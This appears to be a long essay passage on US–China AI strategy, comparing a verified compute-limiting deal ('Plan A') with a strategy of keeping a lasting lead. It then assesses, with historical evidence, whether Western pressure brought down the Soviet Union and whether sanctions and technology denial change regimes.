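Opponents of the race need to explain what would replace it. The most detailed answer is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project calls it "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of slower work. Researchers publish everything about how they develop AI, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

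Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why China might sign. Its leaders would share American worries about disruption and loss of control, and they would gain from an enforced tie because they are losing the race. Goldstein and Salib see the same wish to escape second place as an obstacle. In a tie, Americans would give up their lead in return for a much lower chance of disaster.

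The deal does not require the two governments to trust each other. They first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They then trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centers, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. All these chips go into licensed data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect. Both countries follow the same limit on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to control anything stronger.

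Under "mutually assured compute destruction", both sides lose the computing power they have added since signing the deal if it breaks down. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centers, or both could build theirs in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Without such a rule, a collapse would restart the race with far more chips than before the deal.

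The two countries would also have to limit economic growth. Alexander calculates that if the United States grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, enough to threaten China. The plan therefore restricts AI-driven growth to special zones that both sides monitor.

Alexander does not expect the deal to last forever. The New START nuclear treaty expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. The AI Futures Project thinks a secret project using the hidden 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but this depends on how quickly methods improve. If better methods tripled what the same chips could do each year, 1.5 percent of China's stock would match the whole stock's present output in just under four years. Plan A also makes research public,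 so a secret project could use everyone else's improvements.

Critics mostly attack the plan's politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that individual authors gave their plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They also put the risk that the deal would fail or badly weaken in its first decade at about 48 percent. He complains that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the agreement contains no real decision procedures. If American auditors reported a violation and China denied it, somebody would have to decide who was right, and the only certain penalty would be to destroy the computing power that both economies had come to rely on.

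### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Actual diplomacy falls far short of Plan A. According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI safety had halted by then, and the two governments did not agree to resume them until 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi reached no agreement on AI, according to *How A.I. Was the Elephant in the Room at the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026).

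A slowdown also looked unlikely before Trump and Xi's September meeting in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) quotes Trump as writing that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. On the same day, China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". But at the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a new channel for AI safety and pledged to keep working on tariff cuts, as Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

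The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

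None of the announced terms limits how fast either country may develop AI or lets inspectors into a data center. Washington did not offer to relax its export controls, and in the same month it tightened its rules on chips abroad. The safety channel could still be useful if an AI system escapes or if it is unclear who launched a cyberattack.

In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) had asked for little more than this before the September summit. She wanted each side to see what the other feared and how it was managing the danger. She also wanted the talks kept separate from the economic contest. Goldstein and Salib's plan would link the two by offering relief from economic restrictions in exchange for safety.

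### The reply from supporters of a lasting lead

People who want to stay ahead doubt that anyone could verify a deal with the Chinese Communist Party. Aschenbrenner's worry about a secret crash program applies to any such deal. The Soviet Union signed the convention against biological weapons in 1972 and then ran the largest secret biological weapons program in history. That convention had no inspections, so it is a poor guide to a treaty that has them. But a one-party state without a free press can cheat more easily. A Chinese lab that hid a data center with state protection would have much less to fear from journalists, lawsuits and disgruntled employees than an American lab would.

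Their moral objection is that a deal would protect the Party rather than the more than a billion Chinese citizens who would still live under it. Under Plan A, China would legally obtain AI in the 2030s that is as able as the best human experts. Alexander expects that each country would either give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and that China's paramount leader would still make the day-to-day decisions. If AI can make autocracy permanent, as Amodei fears, a successful treaty might help it do so.

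Supporters of a deal can reply that a lead of fixed length would only delay such systems, and that a nuclear war or an uncontrolled AI would be worse for Chinese citizens than Party rule. This reply is convincing if a lasting lead has little chance of freeing those citizens, but if the chance is good, they lose a great deal under the treaty.

David Feith, a former official in both Trump administrations, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that export controls were important for preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages. He called the moment a "historic opportunity". Someone who believes this will see little reason to accept parity while the United States is ahead.

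The three views differ on these factual questions:

| Question | Keep a lasting lead | Settle with the present regime | Restrain both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the United States keep China well behind? | Yes, with tighter controls | Long enough to bargain | Not for long, or not in every field that matters |
| How would the Party react to falling behind? | It would reform, give in or fall | It would bargain but keep power | It would race harder |
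| Would the winner control superintelligence? | Probably, if the lead buys time for safety | More likely if China also slows down | Probably not |
| Could inspectors verify a deal? | Doubtful | Perhaps, if Washington keeps some leverage | Yes, for almost all chips |
| Could outside pressure stop AI from making autocracy permanent? | Yes, and perhaps nothing else could | Nobody should count on it | Racing could also end democracy in the winning country |

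## Did Western pressure bring down the Soviet Union?

People who hope a lasting AI lead will wear down the Chinese Communist Party rely on the Soviet collapse more than on any other precedent. Pottinger and Gallagher take their strategy from Reagan, and Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991". Advocates of coexistence have other reasons to doubt that communist rule in China will end the same way, but their position would be harder to defend if outside pressure alone had once ended it in a superpower.

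People often conflate the Soviet Union's retreat from the Cold War with its breakup. Between about 1987 and 1990, Moscow retreated by cutting its army and giving up control of Eastern Europe. The Soviet state broke up in 1991. There is good evidence that Western pressure contributed to the retreat, but much less that it caused the breakup.

### From Afghanistan to the end of the Union

The Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, which ended a decade of easing tension between the superpowers. President Carter embargoed grain sales and began to raise military spending. Reagan took office in January 1981 and raised it much faster. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to shoot down ballistic missiles. Three elderly Soviet leaders, Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, died in office between November 1982 and March 1985.

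Mikhail Gorbachev then became general secretary of the Communist Party. He first tried to speed up the economy by investing heavily in industry. From 1987 he loosened central planning (perestroika, or "restructuring") and censorship (glasnost, or "openness"). That December he and Reagan signed the INF treaty, which eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. A year later he announced that he would cut the army by half a million troops. The last Soviet soldiers left Afghanistan in February 1989, and in March Soviet citizens voted in contested national elections. When communist governments fell across Eastern Europe that autumn, Gorbachev did not send troops to save them.

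In March 1990 the Party gave up its constitutional monopoly on power, and Lithuania declared independence. Russia, the largest of the fifteen Soviet republics, declared in June that its own laws overrode Soviet ones, and a year later its voters elected Boris Yeltsin president. Hard-liners, including the defense minister and the head of the KGB, tried to seize power in August 1991 and failed within three days. On December 1, more than 90 percent of Ukraine's voters chose independence. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the Soviet Union finished, and Gorbachev resigned on December 25.

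### The price of keeping up

The political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, made the most careful case that pressure mattered. They found that the cost to Moscow of keeping its foreign policy unchanged was already very high and rising fast.

Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and dropped sharply in the mid-1970s. In the ten years before Gorbachev took over, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. The Soviet economy had never been larger than 57 percent of the American one, even by a CIA estimate that many economists consider too generous, and a smaller country has to spend a larger share of its income to match a bigger rival's defense budget. If the United States spends 6 percent of its GDP on defense, a rival with half its GDP has to spend 12 percent. If slower growth reduces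 the rival to 40 percent of American GDP, it has to spend 15 percent.

Estimates of actual Soviet military spending in the early 1980s range from 15 to 20 percent of GDP. Moscow also subsidized Eastern Europe, and the goods it got in return for its oil and raw materials were often too shoddy to sell elsewhere. Foreign aid took another 2 percent of GDP.

Brooks and Wohlforth's most original point, and the one closest to the present argument over chips, is that isolation harmed Soviet industry. In the late 1970s, Western and Japanese companies began to share research and spread production across borders, because new technology had become too expensive and risky for one company to develop alone. In information technology and biotechnology, companies formed about 6 new alliances a year in the early 1970s and about 271 a year in the mid-1980s. Soviet industry took no part in this, and Western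 export controls helped to keep it out. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made almost 8.7 million.

Moscow caught up in missiles and hydrogen bombs in the 1950s by concentrating its resources on them. Soviet generals wanted a similar crash program for microelectronics in the early 1980s, but the economy was no longer growing fast enough to pay for one, and a closed economy could not reproduce what dozens of foreign companies were developing together. This helps to explain why the Soviet leadership looked for an opening to the West instead of cutting back at home again. Secretary of State George Shultz recalled that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, told him in December 1987 that his country was in trouble and could not "continue to be isolated". Akhromeyev gave this as the reason Moscow had accepted a lopsided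 missile treaty.

### Reagan's part

Very little of this pressure began with Reagan. The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, ruled out invading Poland during the 1980–81 crisis because it could not bear the cost. Andropov, then head of the KGB, reportedly said in 1980 that "the quota for our interventions abroad has been exhausted". So the Soviet Union was reaching its limits before the American buildup had produced many weapons.

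Gorbachev first responded to the buildup by competing. His plan for 1986–90 increased military spending, and he approved an escalation in Afghanistan, hoping to end the war. Brooks and Wohlforth date his radical concessions to 1988, after his attempt to speed up the economy had failed. But he told the Politburo in October 1986 that another round of the arms race would be "beyond our capabilities" and that they would lose it. Fear of future American weapons seems to have influenced him more than the weapons America had already built.

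The evidence on missile defense is thin and contradictory. At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Gorbachev refused deep nuclear cuts unless Reagan confined his missile defense program, SDI, to the laboratory, which suggests Gorbachev took it seriously. Four months later he dropped that condition for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, although Reagan had conceded nothing. A former deputy chief of the General Staff later recalled that senior officers and politicians "didn't care about SDI" because they were busy with their careers and departments.

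### What was failing at home

The Soviet economy might have stalled even without a rival. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for the country's levels of investment and education. They attributed most of the slowdown to falling returns on investment. They also found some evidence that military spending contributed, but only "modestly".

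In their account, Soviet planners relied on new plant and machinery no more heavily than Japan or South Korea did. The difference was that Soviet factories were bad at substituting machines for workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when machines can easily do the work of people and low when each new machine needs its own operator. One common formula for output is

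Y = [0.4K^ρ + 0.6L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where K is capital, L is labor and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose that K and L both start at 1 and that only capital grows. With an elasticity close to 1, each doubling of capital raises output by about 32 percent. With an elasticity of 0.4, the first doubling raises output by 22 percent, the second by 9 percent and the third by 3 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, but a country in the second position can keep building factories for decades and end up with almost no growth.

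In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, Beare (2008) found an error in Easterly and Fischer's study that substantially changed its results. In *Reply to Brendan Beare*, Easterly and Fischer (2008) accepted the correction but said that a modified model still supported their explanation. Their account of the slowdown is plausible but not settled.

A fall in the price of oil, Moscow's main source of foreign currency, made things worse. The price dropped by more than half between late 1985 and mid-1986, after Saudi Arabia raised its output. Yegor Gaidar, who led Russia's first post-Soviet economic reforms, dated the start of the collapse to that Saudi decision. Saudi Arabia had been losing market share and had its own reasons to raise output, though some of Reagan's admirers credit Washington with arranging the increase.

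The historian Chris Miller puts more weight on politics. In *Looking Back a Quarter Century after the USSR's Collapse*, Miller (2016) argues that Gorbachev knew what was wrong with the economy and had studied China's reforms, but the military, farm and industrial lobbies would not let him copy those reforms. These lobbies dominated the Communist Party, so he could not use the Party to overrule them. Even as a Politburo member, before he became general secretary, he was not allowed to see the defense budget.

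Deng Xiaoping, who led China's reforms, had an easier task than Gorbachev. Chinese farmers were close to starvation and wanted to leave the collective farms, while Soviet farmers had grown used to decades of subsidies. Deng also controlled his army well enough to cut its share of industrial investment from 10 percent in the late 1970s to under 6 percent by 1986. As late as 1991, Gorbachev was telling President George H. W. Bush that he had to cut arms without provoking the army to revolt.

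Gorbachev printed money because he could not cut the subsidies and was unwilling to lower living standards. In *Gorbachev vs. Deng*, a review of Miller's book, the economist Sergei Guriev puts the budget deficit at 2 percent of GDP in 1985, 10 percent in 1990 and over 30 percent in 1991. Brooks and Wohlforth cite 20 percent for 1991, and the data from that year are not considered very reliable. Because the state still fixed most prices, the extra money led to empty shops. Guriev concludes from Miller's evidence that the government's failure to stand up to the lobbies contributed more to this than cheap oil did.

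Miller's account also complicates the case for pressure. Soviet military leaders sincerely believed they needed enormous budgets to hold off a capitalist attack. Western rearmament made competing more expensive, but it also gave the generals a better argument against the cuts Gorbachev needed. Kennan's article contains the same tension, since he thought Soviet rulers used a foreign menace to justify their dictatorship.

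### How reform became dissolution

Gorbachev opened up politics partly to break this deadlock. Elections and a freer press would let the public attack the officials who were blocking him. Miller thinks Gorbachev had no better option, because a leader who tried serious economic reform without first weakening the lobbies would have lost his job at once.

Two other historians hold Gorbachev more responsible. In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), Stephen Kotkin describes the Soviet Union of 1985 as stagnant but stable, and able to last for quite some time. He thinks Gorbachev's reforms destroyed it. On paper the country was a voluntary federation whose republics had governments, borders and a right to secede, but the Party's central apparatus held it together. Gorbachev dismantled much of that apparatus in 1988 to stop his opponents from using it against him.

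Vladislav Zubok argues in *Collapse* (2021) that the Soviet breakup was not inevitable and that an authoritarian reformer like Andropov might have prevented it. In his account, Gorbachev's new laws let state enterprises and cooperatives drain the financial system while he gave away the powers he would have needed to repair it. Zubok also emphasizes that Russia turned against the Union. The Baltic republics were small enough to leave without bringing down the rest, but Russia had half the Soviet population and most of the oil. Once Yeltsin's government claimed Russia's taxes and resources, Gorbachev had little left to govern with.

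National feeling would have mattered less if Gorbachev had been willing to kill more people. Soviet troops killed civilians in Georgia, Azerbaijan and Lithuania between 1989 and 1991, but he never ordered a sustained crackdown. The plotters of August 1991 also backed down. Deng, by contrast, sent the army against the demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and his party is still in power.

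### Did ideas or decline produce the new thinking?

Gorbachev's "new thinking" was a foreign policy that put common human interests ahead of class struggle. Brooks and Wohlforth see it largely as a product of economic decline. Robert English, who studies Soviet foreign policy, criticized them in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002) for explaining the end of the Cold War by material causes at the expense of the reformers' ideas. He makes the same case in a book chapter, *Perestroika without politics*.

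English argues that the reformers had learned these ideas long before the economic crisis. Many began to change their minds in the late 1950s and 1960s through travel, scholarly exchanges and friendships with Westerners, and some concluded that NATO was a defensive alliance of democracies. If so, contact with the West mattered at least as much as pressure. Western broadcasts and the human rights promises in the 1975 Helsinki Final Act probably helped too.

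English also doubts that decline left Soviet leaders no choice. The hard-liners opposed Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests in 1985, the INF treaty in 1987 and the troop cuts in 1988. They had their own program of modest economic reform, a way out of Afghanistan and arms cuts only where the Americans matched them. Their later statements that the country could not afford the arms race are suspect, because several of them were facing trial for treason after the failed coup and wanted to look less like fanatics. English thinks Gorbachev warned about the arms race in October 1986 because that argument was the most likely to persuade a skeptical Politburo. At its next meeting, after Reykjavik, Gorbachev argued the opposite.

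Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, answered that they had called retrenchment (cutting back forces and commitments abroad) the most likely response to decline, not an inevitable one. If the argument from economic necessity persuaded the Politburo, the necessity must have been real enough for skeptics to recognize it. The hard-liners resisted particular concessions but never produced a convincing plan for continuing the Cold War.

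English accepts that economic decline was "clearly a necessary factor", and Brooks and Wohlforth accept that it was not sufficient. They disagree about how differently another leader would have behaved. Suppose that in 1985 the Politburo had chosen Grigory Romanov, the hard-line secretary in charge of the defense industry. Brooks and Wohlforth's view implies that he would probably have had to cut back within a few years, while English's implies that he could have muddled through into the 1990s. The evidence favors Brooks and Wohlforth on the need for some cuts, since even Brezhnev had begun to economize, but it favors English on how far the cuts went, because it is hard to imagine Romanov letting East Germany go.

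### Being behind was not enough

Western superiority cannot by itself explain the Soviet crisis of the late 1980s, because the income gap had hardly changed for decades. In 1961, when Nikita Khrushchev promised to overtake the United States, Soviet income per head was 36 percent of the American level, by the figures Guriev uses. In 1980 it was 35 percent, and the Party was still firmly in control. By 1989 it had slipped to 31 percent.

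Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the trend in the Soviet Union's gap with the West mattered more than its size. Soviet leaders could tolerate being behind as long as they believed they were catching up, but by the early 1980s they no longer believed it. This is a good answer, but it makes the precedent less useful to people who want a lasting AI lead. If China stayed a few months behind, its position would be more like the Soviet Union's in 1961 than in 1985. Reproducing the conditions of 1985 would require the lead to keep growing for long enough that the Chinese Communist Party could not treat it as a temporary setback.

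Western pressure also eased as the Soviet system collapsed, which doesn't fit well with the theory that maximum pressure brought it down. Congress stopped increasing the defense budget in real terms after 1985. In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era. West Germany gave Moscow billions of marks in 1990 as part of the settlement over German unification. Bush discouraged the breakup of the Soviet Union less than five months before it happened, warning Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism" in a speech in Kyiv on August 1, 1991.

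Supporters of pressure can reply that it works with a delay, and that the West relaxed only because Moscow was already giving in. That fits the arms agreements. But the relaxation probably made further reform possible, since a leader can hardly risk experimenting with elections while a hostile rival is gaining on him. Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, argues that any explanation of the Soviet collapse must give nuclear weapons a central place. Brooks and Wohlforth also mention that these weapons gave Moscow a margin of safety. Gorbachev could cut half a million troops and lose his allies without fear of invasion, because he still had thousands of nuclear warheads.

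Other communist governments survived much worse. When Soviet subsidies stopped, Cuba's economy shrank by about a third in a few years. North Korea went through a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Both countries were poorer and more isolated than the Soviet Union ever was under Gorbachev, and the United States was hostile to both. Neither regime fell or held a free election. The communist governments of China, Vietnam and Laos also survived. The five governments differed on markets, but none let rival parties compete for power.

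Relative decline can make a country retreat abroad without changing who rules it or how. Brooks and Wohlforth note that Britain's economy grew 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than Germany's between 1893 and 1913, close to the Soviet lag behind America in the decade before Gorbachev. Britain cut its commitments abroad and sought better relations with its rivals, but it kept its system of government.

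Brooks and Wohlforth accept this limit, writing that they set out to explain the change in Soviet foreign policy, "not the collapse of the Soviet Union". So even the best argument for pressure supports only the mildest hoped-for outcome, a change in a rival's foreign conduct. The political opening depended on how Gorbachev chose to fight his own bureaucracy, and the breakup depended on the republics, Yeltsin and the refusal to use force. Pressure may still have been a remote cause, since Gorbachev might have needed reform less urgently without it, but another leader could have turned back at any step from there to December 1991.

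### What the fifteen successor states became

The Soviet collapse left some former Soviet citizens freer and many others under a different dictatorship. In its 2025 report, the research organization Freedom House rated only three of the fifteen successor states, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, as free. It rated Armenia, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine partly free, and the other eight, including Russia, Belarus and all five Central Asian states, not free. The three free countries have about 6 million people, roughly 2 percent of the population of the former Soviet Union. They had been independent between the world wars, and they joined the European Union and NATO in 2004.

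American strategy had centered on Russia, and Russian democracy was in trouble within two years of the Soviet collapse. In October 1993, Yeltsin ordered tanks to shell the parliament, which had been resisting his reforms. Miller writes that only this attack broke the old coalition of military, industrial and farm interests. A new constitution then gave the president most of the power. Output fell by about 40 percent during the 1990s, and many Russians came to associate democracy with poverty and theft.

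Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer, succeeded Yeltsin at the end of 1999. Within five years the state had taken control of the main independent television channel, jailed the country's richest businessman and abolished the election of regional governors. Freedom House downgraded Russia from "Partly Free" to "Not Free" in its rating for 2004. Putin changed the constitution in 2020 so he could stay in office until 2036. After he launched the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, his government made it a crime to contradict its account of the war. His best-known opponent, Alexei Navalny, died in an Arctic prison in 2024.

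Eastern Europe and the Baltic states are free, and Russia is much weaker than the Soviet Union was, so a supporter of containment could still call this a success. But regime change did not produce a lasting democracy in Russia or permanently end the threat to its neighbors.

### What would have to happen again

A strategy that aims to repeat 1985–91 in China would need most of the following conditions, and several of them are missing.

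- The rival has to be losing ground, year after year, in something its leaders care about. Chinese income per head was 8 percent of the American level in 1989. By 2017, Guriev notes, it had reached about the relative level of the late Soviet Union, but China had got there by rising.
- Competing has to be ruinously expensive. At 60 percent of American GDP, China could match a US defense budget of 3 percent with 5 percent of its own, a third or less of the Soviet burden. The usual estimates put its actual spending below 2 percent.
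- The rival has to be cut off from the world's most advanced production. China is cut off from the best chips but not from world trade, and foreign companies depend on its factories.
- A leader has to come to power who wants deep reform, cannot get it through the Party, and turns to the public for help. No outside power chose Gorbachev, and the Politburo that did choose him did not expect what followed.
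- That leader has to refuse to shoot, and the security services have to fail if they try to take over. Xi Jinping regularly tells Chinese officials to study the Soviet collapse, and Miller thinks the main lesson Xi draws is never to relax the Party's grip.
- The state has to have ready-made parts that can leave. Russians were only about half of the Soviet population, while Han Chinese are more than 90 percent of China's, and its provinces have no legal right to secede.
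- The leader has to feel safe enough from foreign attack to take risks at home. A lead in AI that threatened China's nuclear deterrent would remove the protection that Gorbachev had.

In *Ideology and the Cold War*, the historian Mark Kramer doubts that even fully open archives could settle whether power or ideas drove the Cold War. But Soviet military files from 1983 to 1988 could show how much the generals feared falling further behind. For a strategy aimed at China, better evidence would be a case in which an autocracy fell steadily behind a rival and then opened its political system under a leader who had not previously wanted to.

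## Do sanctions and technology denial change regimes?

The Soviet collapse is only one case, but governments have imposed sanctions more than a thousand times. Anyone who hopes to wear down the Chinese Communist Party by withholding technology assumes that such pressure changes regimes at least some of the time. Advocates of coexistence do not need that assumption, because they would use the same controls to bargain or to keep a military edge, and neither aim requires the Party to lose power.

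*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the largest collection of sanctions cases, 1,547 between 1950 and 2023. It reports that after Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, economists tended to expect sanctions to drive Saddam Hussein out within a year, while many political scientists doubted it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, scholars in both fields expected serious economic damage, and almost none expected Russia to leave. Governments may have lowered their hopes too, since they now hardly ever declare that their sanctions aim to destabilize a regime.

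### One in three, or one in twenty

The best-known success rate for sanctions comes from Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. An episode can therefore count as a success if sanctions made a modest contribution (3) to a goal that was partly achieved (3).

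By this standard, 70 of 204 episodes succeeded, or 34 percent. Modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded about half the time. Attempts to change a regime or make it more democratic succeeded in 25 of 80 cases, or 31 percent.

That would be a respectable rate for a policy much cheaper than war, but the rate depends heavily on the target. Attempts at regime change succeeded against 78 percent of democracies and 23 percent of autocracies. They succeeded 46 percent of the time when the two countries had been on cordial terms, and 15 percent when they had been antagonists. In the median sanctions episode, counting those with goals other than regime change, the sanctioning side's economy was nearly 105 times as large as the target's, whereas America's is about one and a half times as large as China's. Hufbauer and colleagues warn against expecting as much from sanctions on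 "very large targets that are strong, stable, hostile, and autocratic", a description that fits China.

The political scientist Robert Pape, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), thought even these figures were far too high. He accepted only five of the 40 successes in the previous edition of the book. Of the other 35, he found that force had decided 18, the target had conceded nothing important in eight, six were commercial disputes, and three were unclear. After he removed the cases he did not regard as sanctions, there were five successes in 85 cases, or about 6 percent.

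None of the 11 supposed successes at destabilizing a government survived his recount:

| What decided the outcome, according to Pape | Target, with the year sanctions began |
|---|---|
| A coup with American backing | Iran (1951), Laos (1956), Brazil (1962), South Vietnam (1963), Chile (1970) |
| Military defeat | Uganda (1972), Nicaragua (1977) |
| A military threat | Dominican Republic (1960), Rhodesia (1965) |
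| Not a political dispute | Finland (1958) |
| Either sanctions or force would have been enough | Lesotho (1982) |

Of Pape's five remaining successes, Nepal comes closest to regime change. India partly closed the border in 1989 because Nepal had bought Chinese anti-aircraft guns, and thirteen months later the king gave up power to a government that agreed to consult India on defense. Pape thinks the crisis was mainly domestic, and few countries depend on a neighbor as much as Nepal depends on India.

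Pape disagrees with Hufbauer and his colleagues partly because they count success differently. Pape counts only what sanctions can do by themselves, while the others also credit sanctions for helping campaigns that relied on soldiers or spies. Pape's standard is better for judging Pottinger and Gallagher's strategy. They say they want neither subversion nor war, so successes that needed a coup don't show that their strategy would work.

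Hufbauer updated the figures in 2014 in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Since 1970, 22 of 73 attempts at regime change or democratization had succeeded. When the United States acted alone, for any purpose, it succeeded in 11 of 54 cases, compared with 10 of 19 before 1970. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.5. The difference is partly due to governments lifting sanctions that have worked, but these figures do not support the idea that a regime that has held out for ten years will give way in the next ten.

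### Which rulers lose power

Sanctions endanger some leaders. *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?* (Marinov 2005) compared leaders under economic pressure with others across many countries and years, and found that the pressure made leaders more likely to lose office. Marinov argues that sanctions can coerce a government only if they threaten its leader's hold on power. But a leader can fall while the regime survives, as happens regularly in democracies. A later review of the research, *Economic sanctions and political stability and violence in target countries*, concludes that sanctions threaten elected leaders but have no discernible effect on the stability of autocracies, except for personalist dictatorships.

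In a personalist dictatorship, access to office depends on a single ruler's favor. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright explained in 2010 that such rulers are vulnerable to sanctions because they buy loyalty with patronage, often using money from abroad. When that money runs out, their supporters have little reason to stay. A single-party regime can raise more in taxes and shift spending toward rewarding its supporters and repressing its opponents. Its rival factions also have a reason to cooperate, because they all owe their careers to the party. Escribà-Folch and Wright later added that oil income can protect any type of dictatorship.

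Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti (2026), in *Sanctions Effectiveness, Development and Regime Type*, tested these ideas on 309 episodes from 1990 to 2018 and also found that single-party regimes resisted best. They measured whether targets complied with the demands made of them, and compliance usually falls well short of the regime's collapse. China has a ruling party of about 100 million members and a modern tax system, so on this evidence it is among the hardest targets.

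One result from Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti is more encouraging for advocates of chip controls. Rich countries withstood economic sanctions better than poor ones, but wealth gave them no protection when donors suspended aid. The researchers suggest that a sanctioned country can usually find other trading partners, while replacement donors are rare. The most advanced chips also have few suppliers, so a ban on them may be harder to get around than a ban on oil or grain. However, losing chips does not leave a government short of money in the way that losing aid can.

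### Do sanctions make autocracies less free?

Peksen and Drury (2010), in *Coercive or corrosive*, found that sanctions usually make the target government more repressive, so using them to liberalize a country could backfire. In data from 1972 to 2000, sanctions reduced democratic freedoms both immediately and over the longer term, and comprehensive sanctions did more harm than limited ones. Peksen and Drury argue that a government facing economic hardship and more opposition cracks down to stay in power.

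In *The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions*, von Soest and Wahman (2014) criticized earlier work for mixing sanctions with very different purposes. Using American, European and UN sanctions on autocracies between 1990 and 2010, they separated those that explicitly demanded democracy from those aimed at other issues, such as nuclear weapons or terrorism. Sanctions in general had no clear effect on democracy, but those that demanded it were associated with higher democracy scores. Their longer article, *Are democratic sanctions really counterproductive?*, also links these sanctions to more changes of leader and regime.

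After Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, closed the legislature in 1992, the United States withheld aid and blocked loans, and he agreed to hold elections. In Guatemala in 1993, the army removed a president who had dissolved parliament. Both governments depended on American money or goodwill, and both could see what they had to do to get it back. Belarus and Zimbabwe were under similar sanctions for years without liberalizing. The successes were usually limited, with a closed autocracy remaining an autocracy but holding multiparty elections.

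The two findings cover different periods and different kinds of sanctions, so they are easier to reconcile than they look. For China, they have the same implication. Washington justifies its chip controls on national security grounds and does not offer to lift them in return for elections or a freer press. The controls are therefore the kind of sanction for which von Soest and Wahman found no democratic benefit.

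Propaganda also matters. *Sanctions can be counter-productive in instigating democratic reform in authoritarian regimes* (Grauvogel and von Soest, 2015) found that sanctions strengthen a regime that manages to use them to justify its rule, for example by presenting itself as the nation's defender.

### Successes that leave no trace

All these counts have a selection problem. A target that expects to give in has every reason to do so when threatened, before sanctions begin, so the sanctions that governments impose fall mostly on stubborn targets. Suppose a government threatens 100 countries, 40 give in at once, and it sanctions the other 60, of which 12 give in later. A list of imposed sanctions would show a success rate of 20 percent, although economic pressure worked in 52 of the 100 cases.

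The threat of sanctions is sometimes enough. In the 1970s, threats alone persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to drop their nuclear weapons programs, according to Hufbauer's 2014 essay, and in 1996 a threat helped reverse a coup in Paraguay. But threats alone probably seldom persuade a ruler to give up power, because losing it would be worse for him than almost any sanction.

Sanctions can also look more effective than they are if governments prefer to sanction regimes that are already unstable, since some of those regimes would have fallen anyway. Major (2012) argues that dictatorships are vulnerable mainly in "windows of opportunity", when they already face unrest at home. On that view, a foreign government has to wait for a crisis that it can then make worse. *The causal effect of economic sanctions on political stability* (2025) gives outside pressure a larger role, arguing that hardship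 itself turns people against their government and leads them to mobilize.

South Africa is the most attractive precedent for supporters of sanctions, but its government answered to white voters, and China's rulers answer to no comparable electorate. Foreign banks stopped renewing South Africa's loans in 1985, Western governments tightened sanctions the next year, and white rule ended in 1994. White voters had backed negotiations in a 1992 referendum. The government also faced a mass movement at home, which it feared less because the Cold War had ended.

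### Cuba, Iraq and Iran

Cuba has been under an American embargo since the early 1960s. The United States had been Cuba's main customer, but the Soviet Union bought Cuba's sugar instead and supplied it with oil. Fidel Castro stayed in power until illness forced him out, and his brother succeeded him. Hufbauer and colleagues count the embargo as a failure.

Iraq had no such patron. The UN embargo that began in August 1990 covered nearly all its trade and, by Pape's figures, cut the country's output by 48 percent for more than five years. The government rationed food, which made ordinary families more dependent on the state. Saddam Hussein remained in power until American troops overthrew him in 2003.

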